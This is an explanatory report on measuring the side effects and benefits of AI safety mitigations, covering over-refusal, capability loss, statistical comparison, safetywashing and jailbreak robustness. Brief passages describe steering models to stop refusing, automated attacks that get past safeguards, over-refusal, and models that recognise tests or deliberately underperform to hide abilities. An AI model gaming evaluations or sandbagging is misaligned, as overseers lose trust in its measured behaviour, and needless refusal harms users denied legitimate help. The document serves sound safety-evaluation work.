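Recent results range from large losses in generation quality to almost none. Guo and colleagues compared two ways to make Qwen3-4B safer, attaching TrajSafe and using Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of the model with additional safety training. MultiChallenge tests whether a model keeps following instructions through a long conversation.

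| Model | MMLU | TruthfulQA | MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.1% | 38.9% | 46.5% |
| With TrajSafe | 71.9% | 42.2% | 45.4% |
| SafeRL version | 63.1% | 34.8% | 35.9% |

The SafeRL version lost about 9 points on MMLU and more than 10 on MultiChallenge, which is a considerable drop. However, Guo and colleagues left it out of their main comparison of harm rates, so it isn't clear how much safety the model gained in return.

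TrajSafe's advice can stop the model from using its knowledge, though it can't erase that knowledge because it doesn't change the model's weights. TrajSafe intervened on 12.5% of the MMLU questions. Accuracy fell mainly in law and medicine, where it sometimes treated an exam question about a patient as a real consultation and told the model to recommend a specialist. The same caution helped on TruthfulQA by discouraging sweeping claims, such as that all Hispanic people speak Spanish.

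In these results, the loss in performance depends on the method and the subject, which is hard to reconcile with a general loss from all safety measures. An evaluator should therefore report results by subject, especially for subjects closely related to the harm, because a drop of 0.2 points in the overall MMLU score could hide a much larger drop in medicine.

### Worse writing

A model may keep its knowledge after a mitigation but write worse. Early detoxification studies measured writing quality with perplexity, while newer ones often use a judge model. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) compares 23 ways of making a model express a chosen concept. Most are *activation steering* methods, which change the model's activations while it writes, and the rest include prompts and further training.

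A judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept (C), for relevance to the user's instruction (I) and for fluency (F). Yang and colleagues then combined the three grades into one:

overall score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any grade is 0

An answer that fully expresses the concept and is relevant, but is unreadable, gets grades of 2, 2 and 0. Its ordinary average would be 1.33, but its overall score is 0. This rule is sensible for text because nobody can use an unreadable answer.

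Side effects generally grew as the steering got stronger. On both models tested, the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, no form of activation steering expressed the concepts better than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects overall. The concepts came from a general list rather than a list of harms, so a steering method for a particular harm could do better. A three-point scale is also too coarse to detect slightly duller writing. An evaluator could detect it with a diversity score or by asking people to compare pairs of answers.

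### Worse service to some groups

Averages can also hide who bears the cost, as they did when detoxification damaged GPT-2's replies to African-American English. Once the evaluator has separate quality scores for each dialect, language or group of users, she can calculate

extra loss for a group = loss of quality for the group − loss of quality for everyone else

Suppose quality falls by 0.5 points for 90% of users and by 5.5 points for the other 10%. The average loss is only 1 point, but the smaller group loses 5 points more than the larger group.

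Yang and colleagues recently tested steering on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as well as English. Steering often worked about as well in the other languages as in English, but it tended to reduce the relevance and fluency of answers more. A developer who tested only in English would underestimate these side effects for people using other languages.

A mitigation can do harm where data is scarce, as an example from outside language models shows. Stanford HAI describes work by Wasif and colleagues on hospitals that jointly train a model to recognise Alzheimer's disease without sharing their scans. *Differential privacy*, which adds random noise during training so that nobody can identify a patient from the model, reduced accuracy by 14.8 percentage points. Large hospitals could tolerate the noise, but missed diagnoses rose by 21.4% at hospitals with less data. Two methods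 that used encryption instead of noise kept fairness more stable but needed two to three times as much computing power.

### Increases in other harms

A mitigation for one harm may increase another. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested this for activation steering with *SteeringSafety*, an 18-dataset benchmark first released as SteeringControl. They steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to reduce bias or hallucination, then measured the models' behaviour in other areas, including flattery, reasoning, moral judgment and political opinions.

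They call the unintended change *entanglement*. If steering changes the scores on n other datasets by d₁ to dₙ,

entanglement = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n]

Squaring prevents gains and losses from cancelling. If one score rises by 10 points, another falls by 10 and two stay the same, the average change is zero but the entanglement is √(200/4), or about 7.1 points. The entanglement would be the same if both scores had risen by 10. Readers also need the individual scores, because the formula measures unintended change without distinguishing improvement from damage.

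All five steering methods caused substantial entanglement. Scores fell most, by up to 76%, on social behaviours, which include flattering users, favouring particular brands and prolonging conversations unnecessarily. Steering against hallucination also shifted political opinions, in one case 25% to the right and in another 28% to the left. These changes occurred even though the default settings excluded any steering that greatly changed the model's word probabilities on ordinary instructions.

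Siu and colleagues also steered models to stop refusing, as a test of how easily someone could remove the safeguard rather than as a mitigation. This changed scores on moral dilemmas by up to 26%. They did not steer models toward refusing, because earlier work had found that this makes models refuse everything. The strong patch that Han and Takahashi tested on the Qwen models came close to having that effect.

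Even steering for an unrelated purpose can weaken a model's defences. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that such steering can help otherwise weak attacks succeed, and links the effect to overlap between the steering direction and the model's refusal direction.

Stanford HAI concludes that improving fairness, privacy, robustness or safety tends to worsen one of the others. Its most direct evidence comes from Kemmerzell and Schreiner, who trained image classifiers on four face datasets. Differential privacy improved privacy on all four but reduced fairness, and in some set-ups accuracy fell by up to 33 points. Fairness methods improved fairness only on the most unbalanced dataset and reduced robustness on all four. Training on more varied images improved robustness and accuracy with only minor losses of privacy and fairness. The size of the trade-off therefore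 depends heavily on the method.

These results may not carry over to chatbots, and Stanford HAI notes that the studies concern specific tasks rather than general-purpose systems. The only language model study it describes, by Cecchini and colleagues, scored 11 finished models. Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxicity (0.98 out of 1), while GPT-4 led on robustness and accuracy. But comparing different models can't show that making a model less toxic makes it less accurate.

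Mitigations can also affect each other. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that the parts of an AI system can amplify, weaken or cancel one another's effects. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot that she feels overwhelmed. The system retrieves her recent messages about deadlines, a classifier flags her as having a mental health crisis, and the company files a formal report. Someone who tested only the classifier would count one false alarm and miss its consequences. Neumann and Singh don't measure how often such failures happen, but testing the complete system would detect them.

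### Delay and computing cost

A safeguard that reads every message takes time. Guo and colleagues measured the average time per turn on the same hardware, with Llama 3.1 8B as the chatbot:

| Safeguard | Time per turn | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 seconds | |
| TrajSafe | 12.9 seconds | 34% |
| GPT-oss-safeguard | 18.3 seconds | 90% |

Size probably explains much of the difference, since TrajSafe has 3 billion parameters and GPT-oss-safeguard has 20 billion. Both have to finish before the chatbot starts writing, because their advice goes into its prompt. A classifier that only approves or blocks a request could run while the chatbot writes, and the user would wait longer only if the classifier finished after the chatbot.

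The test appears to have used the 132 harmful conversations, but most real users have harmless ones. TrajSafe intervenes on 5% of turns in harmless conversations and 40% in harmful ones, so the delay could differ between them. Refusals are short, so a mitigation that refuses more often can also make a system look faster. The evaluator should time harmless requests that both versions answer, and report the slowest response times as well as the average.

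Computation needs to be measured separately from response time, because buying more hardware can shorten the response time without reducing the computation. Some mitigations add almost nothing to either. Han and Takahashi needed only one or two minutes on a single graphics processor to calculate the direction for their mild patch. The patch becomes part of the model's weights, so it adds no step when the model answers.

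### Which costs are avoidable

A side effect is avoidable if another method achieves the same reduction in harm without it. Some over-refusal is clearly avoidable. Han and Takahashi had calculated their direction using harmless prompts from the over-refusal and capability tests, and they suspected that this pushed the patch away from good behaviour on those tests. They replaced the prompts with ordinary instructions and tried the new patch on two models where the old one had done badly. The old patch had worsened over-refusal by 4.8 and 4.2 points, while the new one improved it by 1.2 and 4.5. On the second model, though, the safety gain shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6.

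Losing knowledge is harder to avoid when harmless and malicious users need the same fact. Li and colleagues studied this in an invented world of drugs and their effects, where they could control everything a small model learned. They counted "Drug B leads to heart failure" as harmless, since a patient may ask about side effects, and "Heart failure can be caused by drug B" as harmful, since it answers someone who wants to cause heart failure.

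Removing only the second kind of sentence from the training data did not make the model safe. The model still learned the fact from the first kind, and attackers who supplied the opening words of its reply got a harmful answer up to 30.6% of the time. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought that rate close to zero, but also reduced accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

Li and colleagues then kept the side effects in the data and trained the model to label each passage as safe or unsafe while writing, and to stop when it wrote something unsafe. Accuracy was 75.0%, and the same attack succeeded 7.6% of the time. Most of the lost accuracy was therefore avoidable if the aim was to stop the model from telling poisoners what to use, but the loss was intended if the aim was to keep that knowledge out of the model.

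The right aim depends on who controls the model. In a separate experiment on real text, Li and colleagues trained a larger model in the same way and let attackers fine-tune it on harmful examples. Attacks succeeded 7% of the time when the developer controlled how the model was fine-tuned and run, and 79.5% without that control. For a model that anyone can download, a developer may have to remove dangerous knowledge and accept that the model will fail to answer some harmless questions.

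Before testing a mitigation meant to remove certain knowledge from a model, the evaluator can mark the benchmark questions that ask for that knowledge. Wrong answers to those questions are an intended effect, so she can report them separately from any drop in accuracy on the other questions.

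## Comparing the mitigated model with its baseline

Measurements of harm and side effects show what a mitigation did only if the mitigated model and its baseline differ in no other way. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests and also rewrites its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before every conversation). If harmful answers then fall by half, the developer can't tell which change was responsible.

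### Designing the comparison

The evaluator should change one thing at a time, keeping the same underlying model, system prompt, tools and *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Fraser and colleagues in which changing the temperature substantially affected safety results. An evaluator who wants to combine two mitigations needs four versions: one with neither, one with each alone, and one with both.

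Every version, or *arm*, of the comparison should get the same prompts. Otherwise one arm might look safer because its prompts happened to be easier. The evaluator can also see which answers changed when the prompts are identical, which makes small effects much easier to detect.

Most mitigations have an adjustable strength, such as a filter's threshold or the number of safety examples in the training data, so results from a single setting can be misleading. At its strong setting, the patch by Han and Takahashi made the Qwen models refuse almost every harmless prompt, while the mild setting did little damage. An evaluator who tests three or four settings per method can compare two methods where they cause the same number of needless refusals and see which leaves less harm.

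One arm of the comparison should be a simple alternative, such as an extra line in the system prompt or an off-the-shelf filter. Activation steering looked much less useful after Yang and colleagues compared it with a well-written prompt. If the mitigation is fine-tuning, it also helps to include a model given the same amount of fine-tuning without safety examples, because any fine-tuning can change how a model responds to harmful requests.

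The developer should choose her settings on one set of prompts and test them on another. Suppose she tries 20 settings on 200 harmful prompts, and all 20 have a true harm rate of 5%. Each setting will produce 10 harmful answers on average, but the best-scoring one will typically produce only 4 or 5 by chance, a measured rate of little more than 2%. On a fresh set of prompts, its rate would be about 5%.

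Finally, the evaluator should repeat the runs, because chatbots pick their words partly at random and may answer the same prompt safely once and harmfully the next time. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluations, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces this noise, but answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence. *evalci* cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which found that the *standard error*, the typical size of the chance error in a result, can be more than three times the usual figure once the calculation allows for repeated answers. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce the noise, which is sensible because the evaluator would then be testing a different system from the one people use.

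The design also needs checking. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a comparison between two samples from the same model. Any difference between them must be due to chance, so a "significant" result means the method is faulty. The earlier work it builds on also used positive controls, which are versions known to differ, to confirm that the test could detect a real change.

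### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer has fine-tuned one version of a chatbot on examples of safe answers. In another version, an output filter checks the baseline's answers and substitutes a refusal for any it classifies as harmful. The evaluator gives the baseline and both modified versions 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 acceptable requests that look harmful, and 500 ordinary tasks.

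| Version | Harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests | Refusals per 1,000 acceptable look-alikes | Tasks passed out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 120 | 20 | 400 |
| Fine-tuned model | 30 | 90 | 390 |
| Output filter | 50 | 30 | 398 |

Fine-tuning removed 75% of the harmful answers and the filter removed 58%. Fine-tuning also raised refusals of acceptable requests from 2% to 9%. Changes this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. We can't tell from the totals alone whether the loss of 10 tasks is.

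Suppose the fine-tuned model failed 30 tasks that the baseline had passed, and passed 20 that the baseline had failed. The two versions had the same result on the other 450. With b tasks lost and c gained out of n,

change = (c − b) / n = (20 − 30) / 500 = −2.0 points

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n = √(50 − 0.2) / 500 ≈ 1.41 points

95% interval = −2.0 ± 1.96 × 1.41 ≈ −4.8 to +0.8 points

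An evaluator who treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of tasks would get an interval from −7.0 to +3.0, almost twice as wide as the paired interval. Pairing helps most when the two versions agree on most tasks, as a model and its mitigated version usually do. Averaging over repeated runs narrows the interval further. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of about 4 points for a paired comparison, and 1 to 2 points with averaging as well.

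*McNemar's test* asks whether b and c differ by more than chance. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives a common version of the formula:

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (10 − 1)² / 50 = 1.62

This result isn't significant at the 5% level, which requires a value above 3.84. The formula excludes the 450 tasks on which the versions agree because they carry no information about a difference.

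The evaluator can do the same for harm. If the fine-tuned model stopped giving harmful answers to 100 requests and started giving them to 10 others, the change is −9.0 points, with an interval from about −11.0 to −7.0. The 10 new harmful answers are worth reading individually, because they are not visible in the net fall of 90.

Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report a rate with no confidence interval. Even published intervals may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small.

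### Showing that quality has held up

The fine-tuned model's loss of quality was not statistically significant, but the mitigation may still have done damage. A test with only ten tasks would probably find no significant difference either, even if the damage were severe. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers who find no significant effect test whether the effect lies within limits they set beforehand.

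For a side effect, the evaluator usually needs only one limit, the *non-inferiority margin*. This is the largest loss of quality, fixed in advance, that she will accept as no real loss. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out the logic. The test starts from the assumption that the new model is unacceptably worse, and the evaluator gives up that assumption only if the lower end of the confidence interval is above the negative margin:

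lower end of the interval > −margin

With a margin of 3 points, the fine-tuned model doesn't pass, because the lower end of the interval, −4.8, is below −3. The result doesn't prove an unacceptable loss either, since the interval also includes zero. If the model kept losing and gaining tasks at the same rates, the evaluator would need about 3,800 tasks to bring the whole interval above −3.

The filter does meet the margin. It lost two tasks and can't gain any, because it only blocks answers the baseline has already written. The formula above is unreliable with so few changes, but an exact calculation gives a largest plausible loss of about 1.4 points.

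The margin should be based on the smallest loss that would matter to users. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) instead used 2 points because that was the smallest margin that a test with 2,000 items was likely to support. The paper acknowledges this and says that people for whom mistakes have very serious consequences should use a smaller margin, which would require more items.

*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used a margin of 3 points, or about 16 of its 542 coding tasks, to test whether compressing a model made it worse. The smallest gain from replacing a 3-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one was 5.2 points. After a correction for testing several models, the compressed 3-billion-parameter model clearly met the margin. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions narrowly missed it, each with a p-value of 0.051 against a limit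 of 0.05. Both would probably have passed with a slightly larger margin, so someone who set the margin after seeing the results could have chosen one that let them pass.

### When no harmful answer appears

Now suppose a stronger mitigation produces no harmful answers at all to 1,000 harmful requests. If its true harm rate is r, the probability of 1,000 harmless answers in a row is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is the solution of

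(1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives r ≈ −ln(0.05) / 1,000 ≈ 3 / 1,000, or 0.3%. This is the *rule of three*: after n trials with no harmful result, the rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. At 0.3%, a million such requests would produce 3,000 harmful answers. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would require 30,000 trials with no harmful result.

The rule requires independent trials. Ten runs of 100 prompts produce 1,000 answers, but if the ten answers to each prompt always agreed, n would effectively be 100 and the limit would be 3%. The rule also applies only to requests like those in the test.

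A score of zero is even weaker evidence of the mitigation's effect when the baseline rarely gave harmful answers. If the baseline gave 2 harmful answers in 1,000 and the mitigated model gave none, the models differ on only two prompts, both in the mitigated model's favor. Even if the mitigation had no effect, two differences would favor the same model half the time, just as two coin tosses match half the time, so this is no evidence of an improvement. The evaluator would need prompts that make the baseline fail more often.

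### A verdict that depends on the checkpoint

Vishnubhotla and colleagues show how easily the choice of comparison can decide the result. They studied *SafeLoRA*, a mitigation for people who fine-tune a model for their own purposes and want to keep its safeguards. Ordinary *LoRA* fine-tuning freezes the model's original weights W and learns a small change to them, which is the product of two narrow matrices, B and A:

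new W = W + BA

SafeLoRA edits that change afterwards. It compares the model's weights from before and after its developer trained it to follow instructions and behave safely, and uses the difference to estimate which directions matter for safety. If BA differs too much from its projection onto those directions (the part of BA that lies along them), SafeLoRA replaces BA with the projection. This requires no extra data or training.

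The researchers fine-tuned four small models on tasks with checkable answers. For each model and task, they tried four combinations of settings and saved a copy of the model, a *checkpoint*, after each of five passes through the data, giving 20 checkpoints. Llama Guard 3 then judged the answers to 1,840 harmful requests. The researchers reported only the most accurate checkpoint for plain LoRA, but both the most accurate and the least harmful checkpoints for SafeLoRA.

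| Model and task | Version | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, science | Before fine-tuning | 48.1% | 5.1% |
| | LoRA | 74.1% | 3.6% |
| | SafeLoRA, least harmful | 67.7% | 3.3% |
| | SafeLoRA, most accurate | 69.9% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 4B, school mathematics | Before fine-tuning | 57.7% | 27.0% |
| | LoRA | 72.8% | 8.5% |
| | SafeLoRA, least harmful | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| | SafeLoRA, most accurate | 79.1% | 6.9% |
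| Qwen 8B, science | Before fine-tuning | 23.7% | 6.8% |
| | LoRA | 77.7% | 5.7% |
| | SafeLoRA, least harmful | 67.8% | 6.6% |
| | SafeLoRA, most accurate | 75.9% | 9.7% |

For Llama 8B, one SafeLoRA checkpoint looks slightly safer than plain LoRA, and the other looks nearly twice as harmful. The safer checkpoint's advantage is about 6 answers in 1,840, which could easily be chance. That checkpoint was also selected as the least harmful of 20, while plain LoRA's was not selected for safety. A fairer comparison would choose both methods' checkpoints by the same rule, such as the lowest harm rate among checkpoints within 3 points of the best accuracy, and then test them on new prompts.

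The wrong baseline would also overstate SafeLoRA's benefit. Its least harmful Llama checkpoint gave 36% fewer harmful answers than the model before any fine-tuning, but plain LoRA alone achieved most of that reduction. For someone who is going to fine-tune anyway, the right baseline is plain LoRA, because that comparison shows what SafeLoRA adds.

SafeLoRA had opposite effects on the other two models. It improved both accuracy and safety for Qwen 4B on mathematics, whichever checkpoint is used, but worsened both for Qwen 8B on science. The result also depends on the choice of harmful requests. After training on mathematics, Llama 8B's harm rate was well below its original level on one set of requests, SORRY-Bench, but above it on another, BeaverTails-Intent.

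The largest apparent reduction in harm is doubtful. Qwen 4B, trained on multiple-choice science questions, had a harm rate of 48.7% with plain LoRA and 4.5% with SafeLoRA's least harmful checkpoint. But training on one-letter answers led models to answer harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard often judged these meaningless replies unsafe. Much of the 48.7% may therefore be scoring error, which the evaluator would have to correct before comparing the two rates. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting the perplexity of the answers with the harm rate, so that readers can spot such replies.

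### Safety scores that follow general ability

Comparisons between different models have a further weakness, because more capable models score better on many safety tests even without new safety measures. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave that name to presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. For example, a developer could train a larger model and announce its higher safety score as progress on safety.

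Their test for whether a benchmark is open to this has three steps. They first collected the scores of dozens of models on capability benchmarks such as MMLU. They then reduced each model's scores to a single capability score, using the weighted combination along which the models differed most. For chat models, this one number accounted for about 71% of the variation. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by safety and calculated the *Spearman correlation* between the two rankings, which for n models without ties is

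ρ = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both lists except that the second and third swap places, ρ is 1 − 6 × 2 / (5 × 24) = 0.9. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship, and −1 would mean that the most capable model was the least safe.

These are some of the results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

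| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| HarmBench with human-written attacks | Resisting the attacks | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes | −0.37 |
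| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so by this measure TruthfulQA is as much a capability benchmark as they are. Röttger and colleagues found that developers used TruthfulQA more often than any other open safety dataset they counted. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general ability.

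A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with ability. A model that knows more may repeat fewer misconceptions, and its users benefit whatever the cause. A rank correlation also doesn't show how much a safety score rises with ability, and a benchmark is most open to safetywashing when the rise is steep. But a higher score is poor evidence that a particular safety method worked if the score would probably have risen anyway.

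In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more closely with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks of the same kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was negative, so more capable models did worse. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning ability than with other measures of bias. Benchmarks that used a judge model also tended to rank models similarly whatever they were meant to measure, so part of the agreement between safety scores may come from the judge model.

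Refusal and over-refusal were exceptions. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so scores on the two axes were strongly and inversely related. The fine-tuned chatbot in the invented example follows this pattern. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between safety benchmarks doesn't prove the benchmarks are badly made, because something like bias may have several unrelated parts.

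In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the link between agents' safety scores and their general ability can depend on the metric. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and decides whether each was unsafe. A score that gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, while the share of safe records that the model correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16, although both scores came from the same answers.

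Their results also show that an apparent trade-off between two kinds of safety may not exist if it is based on only a few models. Among seven models, those that were better at recognising safe records seemed to be worse at refusing harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

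### What a baseline from the same model adds

Comparing a mitigated model with its own baseline removes much of this problem. Both have the same size and original training, so general progress in AI can't explain the difference between them.

The Brier score, a measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, is a good illustration. For each answer it takes the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and the score is the average. Lower is better. It has two parts:

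Brier score = calibration error + average of c(1 − c)

Here c is the share of right answers among those given with the same confidence. Suppose model A is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time, and model B is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero. But A scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and B scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, only because A is right more often. In tests by Ren and colleagues, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy across language models was 0.96. They accept that the score may isolate calibration when researchers compare several methods on one model, where accuracy stays roughly the same.

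Even a baseline from the same model can differ from the mitigated model in capability, because the mitigation can itself make the model more capable, for example if the developer's safety examples are also better written than the original training data. The arm with the same amount of training but no safety examples shows how much of the gain comes from training alone. If accuracy rises along with safety, the evaluator should report both and avoid crediting the whole gain to the safety examples.

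Ren and colleagues are sceptical for another reason. They write that researchers have agreed to hold the model constant before, but later work has often ignored the agreement because using a better model is an easy way to get a better score. They would prefer benchmarks whose scores don't depend on capability. An evaluator can't always wait for such a benchmark, but she can publish the baseline's score beside every mitigated score. Anyone who repeats the test with a newer model can then see how much of the improvement came from the model itself.

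### New prompts and other languages

A mitigation may work only on prompts like those its developer had in mind. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test known types of harm with prompts chosen in advance, and only 33 test for new variants of a risk. A developer can do well on the 170 by training on similar prompts. The evaluator should keep some prompts secret, have people who haven't seen the training data write others, and hold back at least one whole category of harm.

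She should also test other languages. Models can do much worse outside the standard form of a major language. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian test of common sense when the questions were in a regional dialect. That test measured ability, and a mitigation may carry over to other languages or dialects better or worse than ability does. The study of SafeLoRA used only English, and its researchers say the effects could differ in other languages.

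Evaluators also need to test the baseline in each language. Suppose a mitigation reduces harmful answers from 10% to 2% in English and from 14% to 11% in Swahili. It removes 80% of the harmful answers in English but only 21% in Swahili. Evaluators couldn't detect this gap from the 11% rate alone, because a drop from 55% to 11% would also be an 80% reduction.

### Deliberate attack

People who want a harmful answer will reword a refused request until they get one. Kaiyom and colleagues compared nine models on HarmBench's ordinary requests and on versions that an automated method had altered to get past safeguards. The altered requests lowered the scores by 25.9% on average. This is a relative fall, equal to about 19 points on a scale of 100. Four of the nine models show how much it varied:

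| Model | Ordinary requests | Altered requests | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.981 | 0.879 | −10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.913 | 0.625 | −32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.849 | 0.765 | −10% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.633 | 0.281 | −56% |

Claude 3 Haiku was ahead of GPT-4o mini on ordinary requests but well behind it under attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell only slightly, but its failure rate rose more than sixfold, from 0.019 to 0.121. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may resist this method. But the attackers didn't adapt their requests to each model, so a persistent person might succeed more often than these attackers did.

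More recent results from the AILuminate benchmark show the same pattern. In an early version of its attack test, most systems were rated "good" or "very good" under normal conditions, but nearly every score fell under attack, some by a full grade or more. The published results identify the systems only by number, so outsiders can't link the size of a drop to a particular mitigation.

Neither set of results includes a baseline, so neither can show how much protection a mitigation adds. To measure that, the evaluator has to test both the mitigated model and its baseline, on ordinary requests and under attack. If the attack raises the mitigated model's harm rate almost to the baseline's, the mitigation stops careless users but does little against determined ones. Attackers should have the same time and number of attempts for each version, and should be able to adapt to the one they are attacking.

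### Later fine-tuning

Customers often fine-tune a model after its developer has tested it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite several studies in which this weakened a model's safeguards even though the new training data was harmless. In their own experiments, most models became less safe in the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered. The smallest model, Llama 1B, went from 9.4% harmful answers to 11.2% after training on school mathematics, while Llama 8B became safer after training on science questions.

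An evaluator can fine-tune the baseline and the mitigated model on the same ordinary data, with the same settings, and measure harm again after each pass. If the two models end up with similar harm rates, fine-tuning has removed the mitigation's effect. Retraining the model does not change an output filter, but anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave the filter out.

### Models that recognise a test

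A model may behave better because it has detected that it is being tested. AISI acknowledged that this could have affected its results on supply-chain attacks. Vaccaro and colleagues mention a related problem, where a model deliberately does badly in an evaluation, which hides a dangerous ability.

Safety training often uses prompts that resemble those in harm benchmarks, so it could teach a model to be careful with anything that looks like a benchmark and change little else. This can distort a comparison with a baseline as well as a single score. For example, harmful answers might fall from 12% to 3% on typical benchmark prompts, but only from 11% to 9% on prompts written to look like real conversations. The first result would then greatly overstate the benefit to users.

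The evaluator can look for such a gap by writing each request in both styles and testing each version of the model on both. She can also check the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test, though a model may detect a test without mentioning it. A stronger check is to release the mitigation to a small random share of users and have people label a sample of conversations from both versions. These conversations are the best evidence of how the model responds to real users, but harmful requests are so rare that the sample has to be very large.

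## Choosing between mitigations and reporting the result

Neither mitigation in the invented example is better on every axis. Fine-tuning left fewer harmful answers than the filter (30 against 50 per 1,000 harmful requests), but it caused more wrong refusals (90 against 30 per 1,000 acceptable look-alikes), and the fine-tuned model passed eight fewer of the 500 ordinary tasks. To choose between them, the developer has to decide how much each axis matters. She can use any of four rules to do this, but each can mislead her.

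### Keeping only the Pareto front

An option is on the *Pareto front* if no other option is at least as good on every axis and better on at least one. Suppose the developer also tried an extra line in the system prompt, which left 60 harmful answers, 40 wrong refusals and 395 passed tasks. The filter did better on all three, so she can drop the extra line without deciding how bad a harmful answer is.

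The rule seldom leaves only one option, though. The baseline stays on the front because it has the fewest wrong refusals and the most passed tasks. A model that refused everything would be on it too, since no other option would have fewer harmful answers. The rule also excludes less as the evaluator measures more. If two options were equally likely to be ahead on each of k independent axes, the probability that one beat the other on all of them would be

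2 × (1/2)^k

This is 25% for three axes but only 0.2% for ten.

A good option can also fall off the front by chance. If the extra line had left 52 harmful answers, 31 wrong refusals and 397 passed tasks, the filter would still be better on every axis, but by differences too small to rely on. The developer might reasonably keep the extra line because it needs almost no computation, which the comparison didn't include.

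### Setting a harm limit first

With a fixed limit, the developer discards every option that does too much harm and then picks the best of the rest on quality. The limit decides the outcome:

| Highest acceptable rate of harmful answers | Options that meet it | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | Don't release |
| 4% | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |
| 6% | Fine-tuning, filter | Filter |
| 15% | All, including the baseline | Baseline |

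Such limits suit harms so serious that no gain in convenience could make up for them. In aviation, for example, before an aircraft system can enter service, it must meet a reliability target that depends on the consequences of failure (Princeton University, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026).

The weakness of a limit is that a small difference can decide the choice if it crosses the limit, while large differences elsewhere are ignored. With a limit of 6%, a mitigation that leaves 6.1% harmful answers and causes no wrong refusals would be rejected in favor of one that leaves 5.9% and refuses half of all acceptable requests that resemble harmful ones.

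The measured rates are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.1% to 4.3% for fine-tuning and from about 3.8% to 6.5% for the filter. If the developer requires the whole interval to be below 6%, only fine-tuning passes. The filter would also pass if its rate were still 5% on a test of about 2,200 harmful requests instead of 1,000. She should therefore check whether an option failed because of its harm rate or because the test was small.

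### Averaging the axes

To average the three axes, the developer first has to express them all as percentages for which higher is better:

| Version | Harmful requests without a harmful answer | Acceptable look-alikes answered | Ordinary tasks passed | Unweighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88.0% | 98.0% | 80.0% | 88.7% |
| Fine-tuned model | 97.0% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 88.7% |
| Output filter | 95.0% | 97.0% | 79.6% | 90.5% |

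Fine-tuning left this average unchanged, even though it removed three quarters of the harmful answers, because the 9-point gain on harm was offset by losses of 7 and 2 points on the other axes.

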